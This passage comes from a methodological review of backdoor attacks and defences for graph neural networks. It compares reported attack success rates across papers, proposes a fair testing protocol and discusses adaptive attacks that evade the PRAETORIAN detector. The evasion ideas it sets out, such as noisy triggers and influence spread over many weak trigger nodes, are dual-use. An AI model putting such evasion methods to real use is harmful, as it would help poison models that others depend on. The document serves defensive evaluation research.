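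Triggers of the same size can differ in how many edges join them to the attacked node. Yang and colleagues found that DPGBA learned to attach its three trigger nodes with one edge on Cora and three on OGB-arxiv. More edges strengthen the trigger. In the example with four ordinary neighbours, attaching three trigger nodes of value 3.0 raises the average to $(1.0 + 9.0)/8 = 1.25$, while attaching one raises it to 0.67.

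Extra edges also make the trigger harder to disconnect. If pruning removes each attachment edge independently with probability 0.9, it disconnects 90% of triggers with one edge but only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of those with three. In practice, the similarities of a trigger's edges are probably correlated, which would narrow the gap.

The number of edges attaching each trigger to the graph can also change which defence looks best. Deleting edges one at a time rivals RIGBD's random deletion only when each trigger has a single attachment edge. Since the attack may set this number during training, a tester needs to count the attachment edges in the poisoned graph.

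### Architecture and dataset

The victim model's architecture affects the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without a defence. In tests by Dai and colleagues on OGB-arxiv, GTA's undefended ASR ranged from 55.5% against GraphSAGE to 94.3% against GAT, so a defence that reduced ASR to 10% would lower it by 45.5 points on GraphSAGE and 84.3 on GAT. Under Prune+LD, UGBA's ASR was 93.5% against GCN, 94.8% against GAT and 84.6% against GraphSAGE. Averaging over the three architectures hides these differences, so testers should report each one separately, with and without the defence.

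*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports results for RIGBD on GAT only for the smaller Cora and PubMed graphs, because GAT ran out of memory on OGB-arxiv.

The choice of dataset can reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues tested several defences against UGBA, with these ASRs (%):

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
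| Prune | 94.3 | 91.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| OD | 57.4 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| GNNGuard | 13.2 | 8.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| RIGBD | 92.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GNNGuard is the best of these defenses on the two small graphs and almost useless on the two large ones. RIGBD shows the opposite pattern, so its 47% average over the four datasets is far from its result on any of them.

The poisoning budget also differed between datasets, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the dataset. Yang and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv. To separate the two effects, a tester could try two or three budgets on each graph.

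### The target class and the ASR without a backdoor

Dai and colleagues used class 0 as the target in every experiment. The choice of target class affects the ASR of a model without a backdoor, and therefore how low an ASR we can expect from a working defence.

The attacks that failed in the tests by Dai and colleagues suggest how far this rate can be from the chance figure of one divided by the number of classes. Under Prune+LD, the ASRs of SBA-Samp, SBA-Gen and GTA converged on nearly the same value for each dataset:

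| Dataset | One divided by the number of classes (%) | ASR of the three failed attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14.3 | 15.9 to 18.4 |
| PubMed | 33.3 | 21.6 to 22.1 |
| Flickr | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 2.5 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The rate can also vary greatly within one dataset. In Liu and colleagues' test of SimGuard on Flickr, it was about 86%, most likely because they chose a much more common class. An ASR of 50% on Flickr could therefore indicate a strong backdoor in one test and no backdoor in another.

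If $b$ is the rate without a backdoor, the share of the remaining nodes that the attack moves is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

provided that nodes already assigned to the target class stay there. GTA's ASR on PubMed after pruning was 28.1%. With $b$ at 22%, the attack moved only $6.1/78$, or about 8%, of the nodes it could have moved.

A tester can measure $b$ by training the model on a graph without poisoned nodes and finding the fraction of the chosen test nodes that it assigns to the target class. Attaching the triggers to those nodes and measuring again gives a second rate. The difference between the two rates is the effect the triggers have without a backdoor, and any attack success above the second rate comes from the poisoned training data.

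The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on whether the tester counts nodes that truly belong to the target class. Suppose 200 of 1,000 triggered nodes belong to it, and after a defence the model assigns 190 of these and 30 of the other 800 to that class. The ASR is 22% if all nodes count and 3.75% if only the other 800 count. Dai and colleagues probably counted all nodes, since failed attacks still had an ASR of about 22% on PubMed, where the model was about 84% accurate.

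If the ASR is calculated over all nodes, including those in the target class, a value close to zero, such as RIGBD's 0.01% on Cora, would mean that the defended model misclassifies almost all members of the target class once they have a trigger. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* does not mention leaving any class out. Reporting the ASR on the other classes separately from the accuracy on triggered members of the target class would remove this ambiguity.

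### Repeated runs

Most of these papers average five runs, which is too few when results vary widely. When Dai and colleagues pruned the Flickr graph and trained a GAT on it, UGBA's ASR averaged 72.2% with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. The standard error is $27.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 12.3$ points, so a rough 95% interval for the true average runs from about 38% to 100%. We therefore can't conclude from this result that pruning weakened the attack.

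Averages can also hide runs in which a defence failed completely. Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against GTA on Flickr without its measure of how strongly nodes affect their neighbours. The average ASR over five runs was 60.00%, as it would be if the attack succeeded completely in three runs and failed completely in two. In that case, an owner who trains one model would have either full protection or none, so the highest ASR in any run matters as much as the average.

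The spread of results across runs also depends on what the tester changes between them. If the tester poisons the graph once and only retrains the victim's model, the spread leaves out the random variation from choosing poisoned nodes and training the trigger generator.

### What to report

Another tester needs the following to repeat a result:

- **Cut-off:** the share of edges or nodes deleted, the matching similarity or error value, and the graph on which the tester computed it.
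- **Tuning:** the attack's settings, including $T$ for UGBA, and whether the tester chose them with the defence running. For the defence, whether tuning used the ASR, which a real owner cannot measure.
- **Stage:** whether the defence runs before training, at test time or both, and whether test nodes keep their edges to training nodes.
- **Attack size:** the numbers of poisoned nodes, clean labelled nodes, nodes per trigger and attachment edges.
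- **Models and data:** the surrogate and victim architectures, the data split, and any rescaling of features.
- **Target class:** which class it is, whether its own members count towards the ASR, and the ASR of a model trained without poisoned nodes.
- **Runs:** how many there were, what changed between them, and the lowest and highest ASR.

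## Comparing defences fairly

Four papers have tested the attacks GTA, UGBA and DPGBA against the same older defences on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Each uses the older defences as baselines for a new one it proposes: RIGBD (*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*), CoGBD (Pan, Chen and colleagues), SimGuard (Liu and colleagues) or PRAETORIAN (Yang and colleagues). If such tests measured a stable property of a defence, a baseline such as edge pruning (Prune) would score about the same in all four papers.

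The papers sometimes agree. UGBA's ASR after Prune is above 91% in every paper and on every dataset, and DPGBA's ASR after outlier detection (OD) is above 90%. Each attack was designed to evade that defence, and these two results seem reliable. For other pairings of attack and defence, the reported ASRs differ by up to 100 percentage points. Each column below is named after the defence that a paper proposes, but the figures are the ASRs (%) that the paper reports for older defences.

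| Attack and defence | Dataset | RIGBD | CoGBD | SimGuard | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, Prune | Cora | 91.8 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 91.7 |
| | PubMed | 88.6 | 40.7 | 47.4 | 93.2 |
| | Flickr | 89.0 | 91.7 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| | OGB-arxiv | 90.5 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 90.9 |
| GTA, OD | Cora | 0.04 | 59.6 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| | PubMed | 0.03 | 40.0 | 97.2 | 94.9 |
| | Flickr | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
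| | OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, GNNGuard | Cora | 43.2 | 28.4 | 100.0 | 13.2 |
| | PubMed | 99.0 | 20.0 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| | Flickr | 96.9 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 97.8 |
| | OGB-arxiv | 95.2 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 97.7 |

The set-ups differ as follows, with budgets in the order Cora, PubMed, Flickr, OGB-arxiv:

| | RIGBD | CoGBD | SimGuard | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned nodes | 40, 160, 160, 565 | 40, 160, 160, 565 | as in each attack's own paper | 10, 40, 160, 565 |
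| Attack settings | tuned on validation data | learning rate and network width tuned | as in each attack's own paper | tuned for a strong attack |
| Prune and OD at prediction time | not stated | not stated | Prune only | neither |

Differences in budget cannot explain the largest gaps. The first two papers both state the same budgets and a trigger size of three nodes, but their results for DPGBA under Prune on OGB-arxiv differ by 90 points.

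### One name for different tests

Some of the papers may have run DPGBA with UGBA's similarity penalty and others without it. The paper that introduced DPGBA used the penalty and reports ASRs of 88.6% to 94.7% after Prune, and the figures in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* all fall in that range. Pan and colleagues class DPGBA among the attacks with no similarity constraint, which fits their low ASRs on the three citation networks but not their 91.7% on Flickr, where the trigger nodes were also very unlike their neighbours.

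The stage at which the tester prunes could matter just as much. On OGB-arxiv, Liu and colleagues report that Prune detected none of DPGBA's trigger nodes in the training graph and all of them at prediction time, with an ASR of 10.7%. Yang and colleagues pruned only the training graph and measured an ASR of 90.9%. If the detection figures are right, all of the protection in Liu and colleagues' test came from pruning at prediction time.

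The papers report similar ASRs for DPGBA against Prune only on Flickr, and the similarity is partly a coincidence. In the SimGuard tests, the ASR of 94.2% was not far above the rate of about 86% without a trigger, and 92% of the nodes had returned to their earlier predictions, so pruning had mostly worked. A similar ASR in the other papers probably means that pruning failed.

The result for GTA under OD is more puzzling. Liu and colleagues ran OD only on the training graph and report that it found every trigger node attached to a poisoned node on Cora, yet the ASR was still 100%. Clean accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 84.4% after SimGuard, so the final model behaved as if it had trained with the triggers in place. The false labels were presumably still there, but ten of them among a few hundred seem too few to do this much damage. On OGB-arxiv, all four papers report an ASR near zero after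 OD but disagree on clean accuracy, which was 65.2% and 66.9% in the first two papers, 44.4% in the third and 38.9% in the fourth.

For UGBA under GNNGuard, the outlying result comes from the SimGuard paper on Cora, the RIGBD paper on PubMed and the CoGBD paper on Flickr, so no single faulty set-up could explain the pattern. Implementation differences may be responsible, as they probably are for randomised smoothing. The version in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* adds adversarial training, and it lowered DPGBA's ASR on Flickr to 27.9%. Pan and colleagues describe only deleting edges at random and combining predictions, and their ASR was 97.3%.

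### Figures that match too closely

Some figures agree more closely than separate experiments should. In the clearest case, mentioned earlier, *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports results for GTA and UGBA under Prune on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv. All twelve values (six ASRs and six clean accuracies) equal those in the 2023 UGBA paper, although the stated budgets and architectures differ.

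The later table very likely reuses the 2023 numbers. Its results for UGBA, 98.89% on Cora and 93.07% on OGB-arxiv, match the 2023 averages over three architectures. New runs on a GCN should have come closer to the 2023 results for GCN alone, which were 99.6% and 94.0%. There are twelve such matches, which are very unlikely to be due to chance.

This does not show that the Prune results are wrong, and it does not cast doubt on RIGBD's own results. The two papers share three authors, who may have reused their own baseline to save computing time. Any reuse was only partial, because the Flickr figures differ (12.56% for GTA, compared with 0.00% in 2023). But if numbers were copied, they are not a second measurement of Prune, and the table compares Prune's performance against one attack with RIGBD's performance against another that had about four times as many poisoned nodes.

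The tests of other architectures contain a smaller puzzle. Pan and colleagues report clean accuracies of 82.60%, 83.05% and 83.56% for an undefended GAT on PubMed under GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports the same three accuracies, but its ASRs differ by one to two points. Shared code and fixed random seeds could explain the identical accuracies, but one would then expect the ASRs to match too.

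Copying a baseline's figures is reasonable when the attack, budget, data split and architecture are identical and the table marks the figures as copied. Otherwise, the tester needs to rerun the baseline.

### How a rival comes out weak

A defence's score can depend heavily on who tests it. For example, RIGBD's average ASR over the twelve combinations of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA with the four datasets is 0.01% in its own paper, 5% in the CoGBD paper, 17% in the SimGuard paper and 65% in the PRAETORIAN paper. The table gives the results for DPGBA as ASR (%) / clean accuracy (%).

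| Dataset | RIGBD's own paper | CoGBD paper | SimGuard paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0 / 85.2 | 12.4 / 83.0 | 0.0 / 1.9 | 75.5 / 81.9 |
| PubMed | 0.0 / 84.6 | 1.6 / 83.7 | 0.0 / 1.9 | 95.9 / 78.6 |
| Flickr | 0.0 / 43.8 | 9.8 / 43.2 | 3.1 / 6.9 | 85.7 / 43.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.0 / 65.2 | 0.0 / 65.0 | 4.0 / 64.3 | 61.5 / 65.5 |

A clean accuracy of 1.9% on a graph with seven classes is far worse than guessing. The detection figures of Liu and colleagues suggest why. On Cora, RIGBD found all ten poisoned nodes with a precision of 1.82%, so it must have flagged about $10/0.0182 \approx 550$ nodes. That is a fifth of the graph, the same share that has training or validation labels in the usual protocol. RIGBD seems to have flagged every labelled node and trained the model only to avoid one class. The same calculation gives a fifth of the graph for GTA on PubMed,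 Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where accuracy also fell to between 2% and 6%.

RIGBD's published rule stops at two nodes in a row with labels other than the target class, so it could not have got through 550 nodes. About half of them would have to carry the target label, and no class in Cora is that large. The baseline was therefore probably not RIGBD as published. The PubMed entry may contain another error, because its ASR, accuracy and recovery rate are all identical to those for Cora.

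Liu and colleagues also tested a version of RIGBD that was given the exact list of poisoned nodes. It lowered DPGBA's ASR on Cora to 1.7% with a clean accuracy of 80.4%, so the training step worked and the failure was in detecting the poisoned nodes.

The PRAETORIAN paper reports the opposite result, with mostly normal accuracy and a backdoor that survives. The smaller budget does not explain this well, because the RIGBD paper also tested DPGBA on Cora with ten poisoned nodes, the number that Yang and colleagues used, and the ASR after the defence was 0.05% rather than 75.5%. Either the attack or the implementation of the defence must have differed.

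Tuning is a less visible source of unfairness. Pan and colleagues list nine candidate values for each of two weights in CoGBD, ten for its temperature and eleven for the strength of its training against suspect labels. A full search would cover

$$9 \times 9 \times 10 \times 11 = 8{,}910$$

combinations. They probably did not try them all, but they list no search at all for the rival defences. Some rivals need one. ABL, for instance, requires the defender to choose what share of the training examples to isolate. UGBA's ASR on Cora after ABL is 15.1% in the RIGBD paper and 55.1% in the CoGBD paper.

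*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* describes the tuning more fairly, reporting that all methods were "tuned based on the validation set". For a defence, this could mean tuning for clean accuracy or for a low ASR, which would push Prune's cut-off in opposite directions. Tuning for clean accuracy will tend to produce the mildest cut-off, since deleting edges usually lowers accuracy. A strict cut-off will result from tuning for a low ASR, but that uses the attacker's trigger, which no real owner has.

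Testers can also make a rival defence stronger than usual. Liu and colleagues report that, against GTA on Cora, Prune found all ten trigger nodes with a precision of 0.86%, which implies that it flagged about 1,160 nodes. Deleting an edge flags at most two nodes, so they must have deleted at least 580 edges, about a sixth of the roughly 3,500 in the training graph. The original defence aimed to delete a tenth. This may be why GTA's ASR after Prune was only 5.3% in their test, compared with 17.6%, 20.6% and 58.4% in the other papers.

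Liu and colleagues kept each attack's original parameters, including its budget, instead of using a common set, and argue that this is further evidence of SimGuard's effectiveness. This approach avoids weakening an attack through badly chosen settings, and the defences still face the same version of each attack. But it prevents comparisons between attacks, because if one survives a defence and another does not, the reason may be the number of poisoned nodes rather than the design of the trigger.

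Finally, the two most common baselines, Prune and OD, come from the papers that introduced the UGBA and DPGBA attacks. Each paper's authors had reason to want a defence that stopped older attacks but not their new one, and little reason to look for settings at which it would stop both. Other researchers' results on UGBA and DPGBA support the papers' main claims. But later papers treat Prune and OD as the standard to beat, so a new defence can look impressive merely by stopping attacks built to defeat those two. CoGBD, SimGuard and PRAETORIAN do not appear in one another's comparisons.

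### Rules that suit one kind of defence

The training-only rule of Yang and colleagues applies equally to every defence, but it favours PRAETORIAN over OD. It leaves PRAETORIAN intact, because that defence works by changing how the model trains, and removes half of OD.

Liu and colleagues changed the measure of success instead. Their recovery rate, which counts the nodes that regain their earlier prediction, favours defences that remove triggers, such as SimGuard, over those that train the model to avoid the target class, such as RIGBD. They also derive what the second kind should achieve on average:

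$$E[\text{recovery rate}] = \frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of attacked nodes that the model assigned to the target class before the attack. The formula assumes that a model that has learned only "not the target class" spreads the triggered nodes evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. If the target class has an average share of nodes, $\rho = 1/K$ and the formula reduces to $1/K$, which is 14% for Cora and Flickr, 33% for PubMed and 2.5% for OGB-arxiv.

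The derivation assumes that the trigger completely outweighs a node's other information, which is often false. With perfect detection of UGBA's poisoned nodes, RIGBD's recovery rate was 15.9% on Cora and 2.2% on OGB-arxiv, close to the formula's predictions. It was 79.5% on PubMed and 77.4% on Flickr, far above them.

The measure is still useful. On Cora, that version of RIGBD had an ASR of 0%, yet about five in six triggered nodes did not return to their original prediction. Whether this matters depends on the application. An attacker who wants a platform to flag a rival as malicious fails if the model predicts anything else, but one who wants to hide a paper from readers in its own field succeeds if the model assigns it any wrong topic.

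### Comparing with a model that nobody poisoned

Papers also differ in what they compare clean accuracy with. One possible reference is the undefended model trained on the poisoned graph. Another is a twin model with the same architecture, data split and settings, trained on the graph before anyone poisoned it. Yang and colleagues report both, and their averages over sixteen combinations of attack and dataset show how much the choice matters:

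| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Change from the poisoned model (points) | Change from the twin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.89 | 0 | −1.56 |
| GNNGuard | 66.37 | −1.52 | −3.08 |
| OD | 65.44 | −2.45 | −4.01 |
| Prune | 65.25 | −2.64 | −4.20 |
| RIGBD | 66.39 | −1.50 | −3.06 |
| PRAETORIAN | 68.83 | +0.94 | −0.62 |

PRAETORIAN seems to improve the model by the first measure and to harm it slightly by the second. The loss on Cora under GTA was larger than the average. The twin's accuracy there was 83.6%, the poisoned model's was 75.9% and PRAETORIAN's was 76.9%. The defence stopped the backdoor but recovered only about one of the eight percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack.

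To separate damage that the defence failed to repair from damage that it caused, the tester has to run the defence on the clean graph as well as train the twin. Suppose the twin scores 84% without the defence and 83% with it, and the defended model on the poisoned graph scores 80%. The defence itself lowers the score by one point, and the other three points are lost to the attack or to its interaction with the defence. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* and Pan and colleagues report clean-graph tests of their own defences, but not of the baselines.

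A twin can also expose a model that has stopped doing anything useful. After CoGBD, a GAT trained on Flickr had a clean accuracy of exactly 40.35% and an ASR of zero under all four attacks. A model that puts every node in the largest class would give this pattern, as long as that class is not the target. If that happened, the zeros are not evidence that the defence works. The undefended GATs of Pan and colleagues had almost the same accuracy on Flickr, so the architecture or its training is a more likely cause than CoGBD. Counting how many different classes the model predicts would show whether it puts every node in the same one.

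Only a tester who poisons the graph can train a true twin of the backdoored model, because the twin must be trained on a clean copy of the data, which an owner who suspects an attack does not have.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

There appears to be no replication study of these defences by researchers with no attack or defence of their own to promote. Until one exists, an owner choosing between defences will learn most from a direct comparison on a graph like their own. The following protocol avoids the problems above:

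1. **Reproduce first.** Run each defence on one attack from its own paper, with that paper's budget and architecture. If the result is more than a few points off, find out why before going on. This step would have caught the version of RIGBD with 1.9% accuracy.
2. **Share the poisoned graphs.** Choose two budgets, one of them the smallest at which the undefended attack still works well. Generate five poisoned graphs for each attack and budget, with a new choice of poisoned nodes and a newly trained trigger generator each time. Save them, along with the triggers for the test nodes, and give every defence the same files.
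3. **Train the twins.** For each data split, train one model on the clean graph without a defence and one with each defence. Record clean accuracy, the ASR without a backdoor and the individual predictions.
4. **Tune with equal effort.** Allow every defence the same number of settings, say twenty, including the old ones. Use GTA for tuning and keep UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR for the final test, so that no defence is tuned on the attacks that decide the ranking.
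5. **Let each defence run in full.** If its authors intended a pass at prediction time, include it. Report a training-only version separately.
6. **Vary the cut-off.** Record ASR and clean accuracy at each value, on the same poisoned graphs, and publish the whole curve. For a defence without a cut-off, vary the setting that controls how aggressively it acts.
7. **Compare graph by graph.** Report the difference between two defences on each poisoned graph, as well as the average and the worst run.

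The job is manageable for a small graph. Four attacks at two budgets, with five graphs for each combination, make 40 poisoned graphs. Testing five defences at ten cut-offs on each of them takes 2,000 training runs, or about 33 hours at a minute per run. On OGB-arxiv, a tester might have to use fewer cut-offs.

Step 6 matters because the ranking of defences at their default settings may change when the cut-off changes. The example here uses two hypothetical defences, one that deletes edges and one that deletes nodes. The loss is how far clean accuracy falls below the twin's, in percentage points.

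| Edges deleted | ASR (%) | Loss | Nodes deleted | ASR (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 0.5 | 1% | 60 | 0.2 |
| 10% (default) | 45 | 1.5 | 3% (default) | 25 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 12 | 2.4 | 5% | 18 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 6 | 4.0 | 8% | 15 | 3.0 |

At the default settings, deleting nodes looks better on both measures. It is also better for an owner who will accept a loss of one point of accuracy, with an ASR of 25% compared with 80% for deleting edges. But an owner who will accept a loss of 2.5 points can get a lower ASR by deleting edges (12%) than by deleting nodes (18% at best). Reporting only the default results would lead this second owner to choose the weaker defence.

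The owner can use such a curve without knowing the attacker's trigger. They set the largest loss they will accept, find the strictest cut-off that stays within that limit on their own validation data, and read off the ASR that the tester measured at that cut-off. That ASR is only a guide, because the owner's graph and attacker may differ from the tester's.

Step 7 makes small differences visible. Suppose two defences have these ASRs (%) on the same five poisoned graphs:

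| Graph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 20 | 35 | 50 | 28 | 42 | 35 | 11.7 |
| Defence B | 14 | 30 | 43 | 23 | 35 | 29 | 11.1 |
| Difference | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1.0 |

If each defence had faced its own five graphs, the standard error of the six-point gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{11.7^2 + 11.1^2}{5}} \approx 7.2$$

and the gap could easily be noise. On shared graphs, the standard error of the difference is only $1.0/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, because most of the variation comes from how strong the attack happened to be on each graph, which affects both defences alike. Defence B is clearly better on these graphs, though an ASR of 29% would still be too high for most owners.

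## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Even a fair comparison measures only how defences perform against existing attacks. UGBA and DPGBA got past edge pruning and outlier detection because their designers knew the rule each defence used.

An attacker can sometimes get past a defence just by changing the attack's settings. Yang and colleagues ran the UGBA attack against the RIGBD defence with 40 poisoned nodes and a similarity setting of 0.5, and the attack success rate was 0.44%. With 10 poisoned nodes and a similarity setting of 0.1, it was 92.44%.

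Research on attacks that tamper with a graph's edges without planting a backdoor had the same problem earlier. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reviewed 49 papers that proposed a defence and found that almost none had tested it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Under custom attacks, all seven of the defences it tested were less robust than reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN.

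### What an adaptive test requires

1. **Knowledge:** The attacker knows the whole defence, including its scores, cut-off, retraining and default settings. Only the random numbers it draws stay secret.
2. **Optimisation:** The attacker trains the triggers against the defence, and the tester tries several ways of doing so. If one attempt fails, the defence may still be weak against another.
3. **Costs:** The tester reports what evasion costs the attacker in poisoned nodes, trigger size and clean accuracy, and gives the ASR of the same attack without a defence.

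The attack's success rate on an undefended model matters because changing a trigger to evade detection can make it less effective. If a trigger escapes detection but succeeds only 20% of the time even on an undefended model, the defence has worked.

### Why a trigger should be visible

PRAETORIAN, Yang and colleagues' own defence, relies on the fact that every trigger needs enough influence on the node under attack to change its prediction. Yang and colleagues argue that the attacker can get this influence from a few very powerful nodes, from many nodes in combination, or from a mixture. A defence that looks for both powerful nodes and correlated groups should therefore leave the attacker no way to avoid detection.

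The theorem splits a trigger's total effect on the model's output into two parts. External influence is the sum of the effects each trigger node has alone, and internal correlation is whatever the nodes add by acting together. Suppose each of two trigger nodes alone raises the target class's score by 0.5, and both together raise it by 3.0. The external influence is then 1.0, and the internal correlation is the remaining 2.0. By the theorem, if the total effect is at least $\Theta$, at least one of the parts must be at least $\Theta/2$.

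This is true of any way of splitting a quantity in two, and it does not show that the defence can detect the larger part. Suppose thirty trigger nodes each add 0.1, regardless of the others. The external influence is 3.0, but removing one node at a time has an effect of only 0.1, perhaps no more than removing an ordinary neighbour. The internal correlation is zero, so the attacker has spread the influence over many weak nodes without creating the joint effect that the argument claimed was unavoidable.

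### The two scores, the cut-off and the retraining

Computing the two parts exactly would take far too long, so PRAETORIAN uses a substitute for each. For internal correlation, it hides a node's features $x_i$ and has an autoencoder guess them from the surroundings. If the guess is $x'_i$, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\bigl(1-\cos(x_i, x'_i)\bigr)^3}$$

A similarity of 0.5 between the guess and the truth gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. Triggers made from a repeated pattern score highly because they are easy to guess. To measure external influence, the defence hides a node's features from an ordinary classifier and records how much the predictions for its neighbours change.

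The full procedure is:

1. Compute both scores for every node in the poisoned graph and combine them in a weighted sum.
2. Pass the scores along the edges, so that a poisoned node inherits suspicion from its trigger.
3. Check whether the scores of the labelled nodes form two separate groups. If they don't, stop and keep the normally trained model.
4. Otherwise, find the largest gap among the top 10% of scores and mark the nodes above it. Ignore any class with fewer than five marked nodes.
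5. If one class remains, take it as the target class and go down the ranking, marking nodes with that label, until several nodes in a row have other labels. The paper gives this number as three in one place and two in another, but varying it from one to five made little difference.
6. Mark high-scoring nodes around the suspects as triggers.
7. Train a new model on the graph without the marked nodes, while also training it *not* to assign the marked nodes to the target class.

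Step 3 deals with a weakness of SimGuard, which always marks some nodes because it searches for the largest gap. The gap in step 4 also matters. When Yang and colleagues instead marked a fixed share of the nodes on PubMed, from the top 1% to the top 15%, they found at least 97% of the poisoned nodes, but most of the marked nodes were genuine. The average ASR was between 35% and 66%, compared with 1% when they used the gap.

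The defence needs both its internal correlation score and its external influence score. On OGB-arxiv, GTA's attack success rate (ASR) was 96% when the defence used only internal correlation, and DPGBA's was 93% when the defence used only external influence. The retraining is just as important. When Yang and colleagues instead deleted the marked nodes and trained normally, the average ASR was still 66%, although the defence had found more than 90% of the poisoned nodes and triggers.

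The complete defence reduced the average ASR of SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to 0.55%. For rival defences, the paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 20%, while its introduction gives at least 35%. The introduction matches the results table, where the best rival, GNNGuard, averages 35.05%. The abstract may date from a draft without Flickr, since the checklist mentions only three datasets and GNNGuard's average without Flickr is 29%.

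### Five attempts to evade PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues then tried five adaptive attacks. The table shows the ASR (%) for four of them, with ten poisoned nodes in the one-node attacks.

| Attack | Without a defence | With PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|
| One-node triggers and true labels, based on DPGBA | 53.7 | 18.1 |
| One-node triggers and true labels, based on UGBA | 92.2 | 6.8 |
| Attacker knows the defence's architecture | 72.3 | 3.0 |
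| Attacker copies the defence model | 98.1 | 0.0 |
| Weak triggers in training, strong ones at test time | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| Several target classes, based on DPGBA | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| Several target classes, based on UGBA | 96.0 | 2.2 |

The attack that copies the defence model comes closest to a real adaptive test. Its attack success rate was zero, but two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the first stage of detection, and the defence found the trigger only through the third. Another attacker might hide that node as well. Clean accuracy also fell to 68.1%, about 15 points below that of the clean models in the Cora tests, so an attacker who only wants to damage the model could still succeed.

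The multi-target test is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper doesn't give the number of target classes. UGBA's high ASR without a defence suggests there were very few, since it did much worse with three or more on Flickr. The test also left out EUMC, the attack built for many targets. A better test would include it and also spread a small budget over several classes, since the defence ignores any class with fewer than five marked nodes.

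The fifth attack, which Yang and colleagues call random disruption, resembles the thirty-node example above. It adds strong random noise to the trigger nodes' features, so that they no longer predict one another, and spreads the influence over many triggers or many nodes per trigger. This attack can get past the defence, and the paper bases its main claim about adaptive attackers on it. The claim is that reaching an ASR of at least 80% lowers clean accuracy by more than 10 points, and that an attacker who preserves clean accuracy reaches an ASR of at most 18.1%.

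The 10-point loss of accuracy comes from Cora. On PubMed, attacks with 640 poisoned nodes, or with triggers of about 50 nodes, reached an ASR of about 80%, and the paper reports only that the average loss of accuracy was at least 2 points. Its appendix states that such attackers "can bypass PRAETORIAN". The 18.1% is the highest ASR among the one-node attacks, not a limit implied by the theorem. Between these two extremes, the paper reports only that the ASR on Cora stayed below 50% for triggers of up to five nodes, except at the largest budget of 160 poisoned nodes.

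Yang and colleagues reply that such large attacks are easy to spot by counting each node's edges. This is convincing for a 50-node trigger, because the average PubMed node has between four and five neighbours, but less so for 640 poisoned nodes with small triggers, because each node would gain only a few edges. The noise is a better clue, because its standard deviation is 30 times that of the original features, so a plot of feature values should reveal it. The loss of accuracy may not deter anyone, because an owner without a clean copy of the data doesn't know what accuracy to expect.

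### Attacks that add no nodes

The theorem defines a trigger as any set of changes to edges or features, so it formally covers SPEAR, which alters a node's own features. But all nine attacks in the tests attach new nodes, and the two scores seem poorly suited to attacks that don't.

PRAETORIAN's internal score, where higher means more suspicious, might even make poisoned nodes look less suspicious than clean ones. If the autoencoder simply predicted the neighbours' combined features, an OGB-arxiv node with the average similarity for clean nodes (0.81) would score about 146, while one with the average for nodes poisoned by SPEAR (0.09) would score about 1.3. CoGBD, which does stop SPEAR, looks for the opposite pattern.

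The external score measures the effect on a node's neighbours but leaves out the node itself, whose features SPEAR alters. Message passing carries the altered features to neighbours, so the score might still detect some poisoned nodes, but nobody appears to have tested this. An owner whose users can edit their own profiles should therefore not rely on PRAETORIAN's published results.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

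A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, because it covers every possible trigger below that size.

The usual method is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many randomly reduced copies of an input, has the model classify each one, and takes the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues used it against SBA in their 2021 paper on graph classification. They made each copy by choosing a random 10% of all pairs of nodes, connected or not, and removing any edges between the other pairs.

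For example, a graph with 20 nodes has 190 pairs of nodes. The defender makes 100 copies with 19 pairs each, and 90 of the copies vote "genuine". A three-node trigger changes at most three pairs. About 73 of the copies contain none of those pairs, so the trigger doesn't affect them. Even if the other 27 all switch from "genuine", 63 votes remain and the prediction doesn't change. A four-node trigger can change six pairs and reach about 47 copies. That could leave only 43 votes for "genuine", so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

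In general, let $p$ be the share of votes for the winning class and $q$ the probability that a copy misses every changed pair. The prediction is safe if $p - (1-q) > 1/2$. With $s$ pairs in the graph, $z$ pairs in each copy and $R$ changed pairs, this gives the condition in the paper:

$$\frac{\binom{s-R}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}} > 1.5 - p$$

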